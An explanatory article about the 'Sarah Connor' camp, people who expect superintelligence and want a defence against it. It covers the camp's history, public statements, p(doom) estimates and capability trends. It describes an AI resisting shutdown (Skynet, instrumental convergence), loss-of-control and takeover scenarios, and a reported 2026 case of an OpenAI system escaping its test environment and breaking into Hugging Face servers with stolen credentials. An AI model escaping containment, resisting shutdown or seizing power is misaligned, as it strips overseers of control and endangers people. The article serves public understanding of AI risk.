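# The "Sarah Connor" camp: the view that superintelligence is coming and must be defended against

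## What the "Sarah Connor" label means

The "Sarah Connor" camp is a nickname for people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans, think such AI would probably be dangerous, and want society to prepare a defence against it. The name comes from the heroine of the *Terminator* films. It is a commentator's label, and people who hold these beliefs may not use it themselves.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Sarah Connor is a college student and waitress in Los Angeles. A soldier from the future tells her that a military computer network called Skynet will start a nuclear war, and that a son she has not yet conceived will lead the human survivors against its machines. Skynet has sent one of those machines, in human form, back in time to kill her before she can have him. She survives, but the authorities do not believe her. She spends the following years learning to fight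 and teaching her son to do the same. When *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) opens, she is in a secure psychiatric hospital after trying to blow up a computer factory. She escapes and tries to prevent the war. She sets out to kill the engineer whose chip will make Skynet possible, but cannot go through with it, and instead destroys his research with his help.

### The four claims and their vocabulary

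Without the film, the position comes to four claims:

1. Superintelligence is coming.
2. It would probably act on goals that are not ours.
3. It could overpower us.
4. So we should prepare a defence now.

Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, defines the term more loosely as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar. It means AI that matches humans across most mental work, so one system could keep a firm's accounts and debug its software about as well as the staff do. Writers often blur the two. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Marine Corps University Press, uses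 them as synonyms, but he also describes how AGI might lead to superintelligence. In his example, a system can write a competitive doctoral dissertation in a month, and its owners run a thousand copies, which use their findings to improve the system. That would start an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI.

The claim about goals concerns agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their surroundings to reach it. Software that looks up a train time hardly counts, but software told to get somebody to Lyon by noon is an agent if it compares routes, buys the ticket and rebooks when a train runs late. Alignment means getting an AI system to want and do what its makers or users intend. Misalignment is a gap between the goals a system acts on and the goals its makers meant it to have.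 Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army War College's class of 2017, borrowed an example from Elon Musk in his essay *A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War*. A superintelligent robot assigned to pick strawberries pursues strawberry fields without end, at the expense of anything else that needs the land, though it bears nobody any ill will. The example also illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to stay running, gain resources and resist changes to its goals. The robot can't pick strawberries if somebody switches it off, and it can pick more if it has more land.

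"Overpower" covers two outcomes, loss of control and the more severe AI takeover. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems. For example, a country might hand its power grid to software and later find that every attempt to remove or correct it fails. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human institutions against human wishes, as they would if the software began using the grid to dictate terms to the government. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report for the judgement that present systems cannot cause a loss of control. They would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The camp's claim is about later systems, so people in the camp can accept that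 judgement and still worry about how long it will remain true.

Another term that comes up constantly is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, though speakers define it differently. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put his at 10 to 20%, though Axios reports that he told CNN anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%; his post appears in RedState's *The Chilling Threat for Humanity Quietly Spreading Inside Silicon Valley’s AI Labs* (2026). Because Hubinger's number has a deadline and Hinton's, as the press usually quotes it, does not, we can't tell from the figures alone which man is more worried.

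Sullivan's essay, written years before ChatGPT, is an early example of all four claims together. He argued that superintelligent AI was realistic, that its makers could not reliably control it, that it could end humanity without malice, and that national strategy should include "effective hedges against the emergence of uncontrolled, hostile AI". His case for the first claim was thin. He relied on the growth of computing power, and what he offered as perhaps his best argument was the harm that could result from wrongly assuming superintelligence will not come. That potential harm is a reason to prepare, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that superintelligence is coming.

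### Three cases at the boundary

The opposite of the camp's position is the tool view, which holds that AI is and will remain a technology people can control, with the same kinds of risks as other powerful technologies. People who share only part of the camp's outlook are harder to classify.

A person who fears only what humans will do with AI is outside the camp, even if those fears are extreme. Cameron himself sounded like this in a 2023 television interview, when he called the weaponisation of AI "the biggest danger". *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes that interview and also describes Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. Whatever one thinks of Lavender, it serves the army's purpose rather than one of its own.

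The camp's distinctive fear is of a superintelligent machine whose goals no person chose. Expecting AI to become dangerously capable is not enough to place someone in the camp. Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, divides people who worry about AI into those who think it dangerous because it is not intelligent enough and those who think it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. Someone who fears a dictator with a superintelligence belongs to the second group but may still expect the machine to obey. Cameron has moved towards this kind of fear, which is about who owns the machine. The Blaze's *‘The Terminator’ creator warns* reports a speech in which he imagined people forced to share the world with a superintelligent entity "that follows the goals of a corporation". Many people hold both fears, and Cameron may be one of them, since he said in 2024 that "the Skynet problem"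 is "an actual thing".

The label also excludes people who expect superintelligence and look forward to it. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira), the host and his guest, the exercise scientist Mike Israetel, agree that "godlike AI" is coming but disagree about whether it ends well. Israetel expects a utopia. In *What the AI debate is really about*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2024) allows that there may be a handful of people who want silicon-based intelligences to supplant humanity. Such people could accept that superintelligence is coming, that its goals won't be ours and that it would win, and reject only the call for a defence.

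But a person can hope for a good outcome and still belong to the camp. In *Thinking About AI*, a series on his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger writes that a superintelligence will pursue its own goals and that there are "good chances" it turns out benevolent. He wants preparation anyway, because with extinction at stake he considers any probability above zero enough. He is near the edge of the camp because he doesn't claim that danger is the more likely result, but he agrees with the camp about the need to prepare.

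The laboratory head who fears superintelligence and builds it anyway is the hardest of the three to classify. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, announced in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. He added that a good outcome was possible but probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". If the label describes a belief, Wang is in the camp or very close to it. If it describes conduct, his place depends on whether building superintelligence can count as defending against it. Wenger thinks it can, and the first item on his list of measures is a well-funded effort to create a benign superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, thinks the companies are "gambling with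 our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but maintained that the company was trying its best. Since the two men share a fear but only one of them left, it makes more sense to treat the label as a matter of belief and the dispute over conduct as a disagreement within the camp.

### Why "doomer" is a different word

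The press more often calls such people "doomers". The British magazine Prospect uses the word for thinkers who fear that advanced AI could decide to eliminate humanity, and contrasts them with "accelerationists", who want faster AI research because of the problems it could solve. Zweibelson divides people into three tribes. His "boomers" expect progress to stall and AI to remain a useful technology under human control, which is roughly the tool view. His "groomers" think AGI can't be stopped but expect careful management to turn it into a paradise. His "doomers" foresee an apocalypse. They include people whose worst fear is that an authoritarian state will get AGI first, so his category covers some fears of misuse that the Sarah Connor label leaves out.

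The larger difference is that "doomer" implies a forecast of defeat. Yglesias points out that relatively few of the people who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Hubinger's estimate is alarming, but it is compatible with humanity having well over an even chance of surviving the decade. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, make a conditional prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Defence makes sense only if the outcome can still be changed, which is the premise of Sarah Connor's story and of the films' best-known motto, that there is no fate but what we make.

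### How well the film fits

Many of the people most worried about AI hate the comparison to *The Terminator*. In a 2021 podcast, the journalist Kelsey Piper told Yglesias that science fiction about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk by making it sound ridiculous. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug collected these remarks to dispute them, and Yglesias took the argument further in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring.

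Their best evidence is a short speech in *Terminator 2*. Skynet goes online and learns frighteningly fast. Its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterstrike will kill its enemies at home. Yglesias comments that Skynet cannot achieve its goals if it is dead. skluug correctly identifies this as instrumental convergence, which camp members also use to explain why a real system might resist shutdown. The 1984 film supports them less well. In that film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination in a microsecond, with no mention of anyone trying to shut it down. The sequel also makes Skynet's becoming "self-aware" the turning point, whereas the camp's argument applies even to a system without consciousness, as the strawberry picker could be.

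On hatred, skluug is right about the scripts, since neither explanation of Skynet's motives mentions it. But Piper is probably right about the audience. Most viewers remember a killer with a shotgun, and those who conclude that the danger is malice will feel reassured when they learn that software has none.

The films' robots are more seriously misleading. RedState's columnist, writing about Coxon's resignation, invited readers to picture rogue machines with ninja skills and expert marksmanship. Sceptics also make the mistake of tying the danger to robot bodies. Yglesias criticises a BBC article that played down the danger partly because AI was a long way from being able to control a body. He calls this a red herring, since the decisive act in the story is a missile launch, which a computer can carry out without hands. The July 2026 event that the press nicknamed "Skynet Day" supports his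 point about bodies. An OpenAI system got out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kellman and Bahr, who report the nickname, add that the Skynet of the films is not at hand.

Sarah Connor also knows that the threat is real. She has fought the machine, heard about the war from a man who lived through it, and in the second film she even has a date for it, 29 August 1997. Nobody in the camp has comparable evidence. They have arguments, trends, some experiments and the kind of estimate that Hinton calls gut feeling. The nickname can hide this difference. Anyone who has seen the films knows that her doctors are wrong, so calling someone Sarah Connor half concedes that events will vindicate them, though it suggests a crank to people who mainly remember her in the hospital. Her certainty may also justify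 actions that a researcher's 10% estimate would not.

In the films, people also win the war against the machines. skluug grants that the fight is "broadly fair" and that the machines never do anything especially clever, since otherwise there would be no film. skluug concludes that an honest advocate should describe the real risk as "worse than Terminator". Not everyone in the field expects a single system to turn dangerous overnight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, has described a future in which many AI systems gain influence as society comes to rely on them, and then fail together. A Vox article used his scenarios to argue that disaster would look nothing like the film. Christiano replied that the influence he had in mind included control of the military, and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator".

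If a superintelligence would be as capable as the camp supposes, armed resistance is the least useful part of the story to copy. Wenger expects that by the time people recognised such a system, it would already have spread across many computers and built defences around itself, perhaps by tricking humans into helping. A defence would therefore have to be in place beforehand. The better model is the Sarah Connor of the second film, who tries to prevent the war rather than merely survive it, though Yglesias considers her method of wrecking one company's research naive. In *Terminator 3* it turns out that this only delayed Skynet, which he finds realistic because rival militaries would go on funding the work. He concludes that somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence.

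## Who holds the view and where they disagree

The view is older than the *Terminator* films. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken wartime codes with Turing, described and named the intelligence explosion in 1965. Good thought the first machine cleverer than any human would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

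Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the organised movement to about 1995 and a mailing list called the Extropians, whose members hoped technology would free people from their biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. In 1998 he declared that his purpose in life was to reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own, "as fast as possible". By 2001 he was asking how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

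The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg were also on the list. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the two of them to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. The people who fear superintelligence and the people trying to build it therefore come partly from the same small circle, and some still belong to both groups.

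Major funding came later. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. He then changed his mind, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus in 2016. Open Philanthropy has spent more than $530 million on the cause, according to Justen, whose employer it funds.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, two established AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, joined the camp. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work that underlies modern AI. LeCun did not join them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. That spring, Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, but the pause did not happen.

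### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Two short public statements are the nearest thing the camp has to a membership roll, though neither is a good one.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its list of signatories opens with Hinton and Bengio and includes the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

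Such broad support was possible because the sentence leaves so much out. It does not mention superintelligence or misalignment, so someone whose only fear about AI is that terrorists will use it to design a virus could sign it. It also does not commit signatories to any specific action.

In the second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October 2025. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, has counted more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

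Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed in 2023, signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many newcomers, including the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

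They did not all sign for the same reason. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and lost liberties alongside extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his support partly by complaining of AI that will "groom our kids" and sell advertising, which is a reasonable complaint but has little to do with a machine overpowering humanity.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are the best-known people who signed only the first statement. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, says he offered the 2025 text to the chief executives of all the leading US laboratories and none of them signed. Commercial interest is an obvious explanation, but people who don't run companies also objected. An OpenAI employee argued that nobody has defined how work on superintelligence differs from other AI work, and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. A critic who had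 signed in 2023 liked the first condition but distrusted the second, because unpopular policies are sometimes right. Russell responded to talk of a ban by saying that the statement simply proposes adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it could cause extinction.

### The camp at the end of 2026

For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Then OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in September staff at the laboratories began speaking publicly about extinction.

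Hinton and Bengio remain the most prominent scientists in this camp. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models which "could evade human control" were on the horizon, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI systems to gain influence gradually, now also sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

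In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how laboratories contain AI that can carry out cyberattacks. That request is narrower than the camp's position, and someone who thinks of AI purely as a tool could support it. LeCun still refused, arguing that the recent incidents reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

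The campaigners disagree less with one another. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once tried to solve alignment and now argues that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods. ControlAI and PauseAI lobby and protest for a halt. In March 2026 both groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside allies whose concerns about AI began elsewhere, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In November campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London.

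Laboratory staff are the newest people to join this camp publicly. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 prompted them to speak out, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he wrote. He claimed that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press say otherwise in private. To explain why they keep building it, he wrote that many at OpenAI have not taken the stakes to heart, while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think no one else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. He wanted the US laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

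Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who backed him the same night, were both talking about future AI systems. Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" right now, but he expects that to change quickly. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027.

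Colleagues joined in over the next two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that the fear was common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, also said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he did not know how likely literal extinction was but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

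These posts make it hard to argue that the fear is a marketing device, since Coxon gave up his job and the others embarrassed their employers. But we can't tell from them how common the fear is, because people who agreed with Coxon had a reason to reply to him, while colleagues who thought he was exaggerating could say nothing.

Alexandr Wang, who runs a laboratory as Meta's chief AI officer, argued in an essay on 22 November that coding is nearly solved. He wrote that AI is kept from greatly surpassing people in every field by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and no longer by a lack of intelligence. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, which he had found with the company's Claude model. Wang considers AI research much less demanding than that, so he expects models to automate it and then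 improve themselves. He finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* points out that Wang's essay does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the essay but observed that Wang never offered to slow down or asked government to intervene. Wang answered the next day in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to use most of its computing power for customers rather than self-improvement. This is more than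 Meta offered in 2023, but it leaves the company free to keep building.

In Washington, the clearest supporters are on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Democratic congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. After Wang's essay appeared, Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari said Congress could not wait until 2027.

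It is harder to tell which Republicans hold the view. Bannon and Beck signed the 2025 statement, but neither holds office. In July 2025, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul and the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene sided with Sanders against a measure to punish states that regulate AI, and the measure failed by 99 votes to 1. But a politician can defend state laws without expecting superintelligence, and Justen describes the populist right as worried mainly about jobs, children and religious values. Although the alliance against the AI companies is bipartisan, the vote is weak evidence that the Republicans in it believe superintelligence is coming.

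### To race or not to race

Tegmark sees a deeper division than the one between parties. Soon after the 2025 statement appeared, he divided people who work on AI safety into two groups. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. The other group says "don't race", because the result would be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. He says the first group tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for medicines. Members of both groups could sign the 2023 statement, but the 2025 statement split them.

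Many people in the field disliked this division into two sides. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark by a self-described pessimist about alignment, replaces the sides with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence later, when people know how to do it safely. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on either plan and hope the other succeeds. On this view, asking people which side they are on drives Plan 2 researchers towards executives who only want to win the race.

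A commenter on that reply argued that someone who has given up on stopping the race, and who trusts their own laboratory more than its rivals, has a reason to go faster, which makes Plan 1 harder. This objection is much stronger against people who run laboratories than against researchers who study how to contain a dangerous model, because containment research is useful whether or not the race stops.

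Events in 2026 support parts of both accounts. Coxon's description of Anthropic matches Tegmark's first group almost exactly. Yet Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in September asking for slower development, and Wang called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy" while leading a laboratory that is trying to build it. Tegmark's split describes policies well, but individuals often fall on both sides of it. It also doesn't define the boundary of the camp, which includes both Hubinger and Coxon.

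### Three doctrines

A different classification comes closer to that edge. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts by what they expect advanced AI to do to the world:

- **Extinction:** humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or loses its power permanently.
- **Dominance:** whoever builds superintelligence first keeps control of it and can then cheaply neutralise every rival's defences.
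- **Replacement:** AI takes over some or most human work, but states and economies survive in recognisable form.

Only people who hold the extinction doctrine clearly belong to the camp. People who hold the dominance doctrine also expect superintelligence and think it could overwhelm any opponent, but they expect it to obey its operators, and they prepare to defend against another country. The replacement doctrine is outside the camp and overlaps heavily with the tool view, though it includes people who are gloomy about what automation will do to workers.

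The extinction and dominance groups are closer in their views than their names suggest. Amadori and colleagues note that many in the dominance group accept that nobody could control a superintelligence whose alignment had failed. They are more hopeful that somebody will solve alignment in time, so a series of bad laboratory results could move them into the Sarah Connor camp without changing their other beliefs.

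All four authors work for ControlAI or for Conjecture, an AI company in London, and this seems to have influenced their map in places. For example, they present the 2023 statement as reflecting the extinction doctrine, whose central claim is that humanity *will* lose control, but by signing it Altman and Amodei agreed only that the risk deserves priority.

### Why the p(doom) figures are not comparable

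Estimates of p(doom) are blurred in the same way. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a Wikipedia list of them, most without dates, and the press has published new ones since Coxon resigned. Only the first two rows below include a recent figure, a deadline and an event.

| Person | Figure | Date stated | Time span | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | September 2026 | Next decade | AI kills all humans | Hindustan Times |
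| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | September 2026 | A decade | AI kills all humans | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Earlier; still quoted in November 2026 | None | AI wipes out humanity | Common Dreams |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 80% (20% in 2021) | 2023 | None | Extinction after loss of control | Amadori and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Undated | None | As above, but also counts deliberate misuse | Amadori and colleagues |
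| Paul Christiano | 50% | Undated | None | Listed as extinction after loss of control | Amadori and colleagues |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Undated | None | Extinction after loss of control | Amadori and colleagues |
| Yann LeCun | 0% | Undated | None | Extinction after loss of control | Amadori and colleagues |

The event each estimate refers to is often misreported or vague. In Christiano's April 2023 breakdown of his views, the only figure near 50% was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20%, so reading the 50% in the list as his estimate of extinction more than doubles it. Amodei's range includes disasters that people cause on purpose, which Hubinger may or may not be counting. Yudkowsky's confidence, like the title of his book, is conditional on somebody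 building superintelligence.

Deadlines also change in retelling. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed it to "by 2030". This matters because, if the danger were spread evenly over the years, a 10% risk in ten years would be only about 4% in the first four.

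Shendruk's main complaint is that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects that they usually come without a defined event or a date. Harford's objection is more useful because forecasters can meet it. They have no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, but they can state exactly what they think will happen and by when, so that others can dispute it.

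### Surveys and polls

Surveys solve part of this problem by putting the same question to many people. The largest on extinction, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from a human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second median should have been lower. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate, and the survey predates the events of 2026.

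In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which scores its participants' predictions over time, asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. According to Insider.gr, Bloomberg's answer to whether AI will kill us all was that nobody knows, and that the next best answer is "probably not", though the odds are still worrying. Harford reports that AI forecasters put the chance of an event of similar size, the death of about a billion people, below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

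Those figures show a disagreement about the size of the risk, not just about definitions. Anything that killed all humans would also kill a billion of them, so the forecasters' estimate for extinction must be lower still. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice their upper limit for a disaster that kills a billion people, and his deadline is fourteen years earlier. He may know something about the laboratories that the forecasters don't, or working on the problem every day may have led him to overestimate it.

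Polls of the public are better evidence of which policies people want than of what they think the odds are. The Future of Life Institute published a national US poll with its 2025 statement, and Hardin's announcement gives the percentages but no sample size. In the poll, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These results do not support Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", since people who did not endorse unregulated development may be undecided or may want a regulated race.

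## Whether superintelligence is coming

The camp's first claim rests on three premises. The first is that human ability is not a physical limit, so a machine could exceed it. The second is that AI is improving quickly and will probably keep improving. The third is that AI can take over the research that improves AI, which would speed up progress further. Somebody could accept only the first two and expect superintelligence in fifty years, but people who expect it within a few years nearly always rely on the third.

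### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Evolution shaped the brain under limits that don't apply to a data centre. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, the adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and neurons typically fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times. Once a company has a system that can do one researcher's job, it can also run as many copies as its chips allow, so even a system no cleverer than a good researcher could outwork a large university.

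Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a list of forecasts by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that machines went from first beating professionals at chess and Go to beating everyone in only a few years. But most work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game, so the same jump may take longer elsewhere.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says we don't know whether superintelligent machines are possible. One of his readers argued that they are not. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the reader concluded that machines will always need human judgement for such cases. The argument assumes that a superintelligence must never make a mistake and be able to settle every question. The camp's definition only requires it to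 far surpass the best humans, who can't settle every question either. The reader allows that machines might outperform people at most valuable work, but calls that AGI rather than superintelligence.

So the first premise is probably true, but it gives no date, and it doesn't tell us whether today's methods will be enough.

### How fast AI is improving

Developers improve AI by using more computing power and finding better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates suggesting that the computing power behind notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. Together, these trends are equivalent to multiplying computing power by 12 to 15 every year.

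The best-known measure of the results comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's "time horizon" as 4 hours 49 minutes. This means the model has an even chance of finishing a job that takes a person that long, not that it can work unattended for five hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 27 minutes, a more relevant figure for anyone thinking of relying on the system. The Decoder adds that the test covered only 14 samples.

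Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and by spring 2026 its successors' time horizons were too long for the test to measure well. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The measure is therefore good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but not of what has happened since.

A newer benchmark from the Center for AI Safety comes closer to paid work, using freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, cited it in a lecture in Toronto on 10 November. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now manage around 40%. That is a very large gain, but freelance jobs come with a written brief and a clear end, and much office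 work has neither.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Nothing on its scale marks human level or superintelligence, and a point on it has no fixed meaning outside the tests. The index is more useful for showing whether progress is speeding up. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic that used the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

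Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of the reasons METR gave for discounting its own result: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

The speed-up is also harder to see from outside the company. The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in September where the "intelligence explosion" was, because he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at released models could see the old rate of progress apart from one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Its study weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute it, because Naam was writing about OpenAI.

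### AI doing AI research

The third premise is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term people use for very different things. In a note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's co-authors explain that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last meaning and states that the company is "not there yet". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares such a system in *Import AI 458* (2026) to a 3D printer that can print a finer print head for itself.

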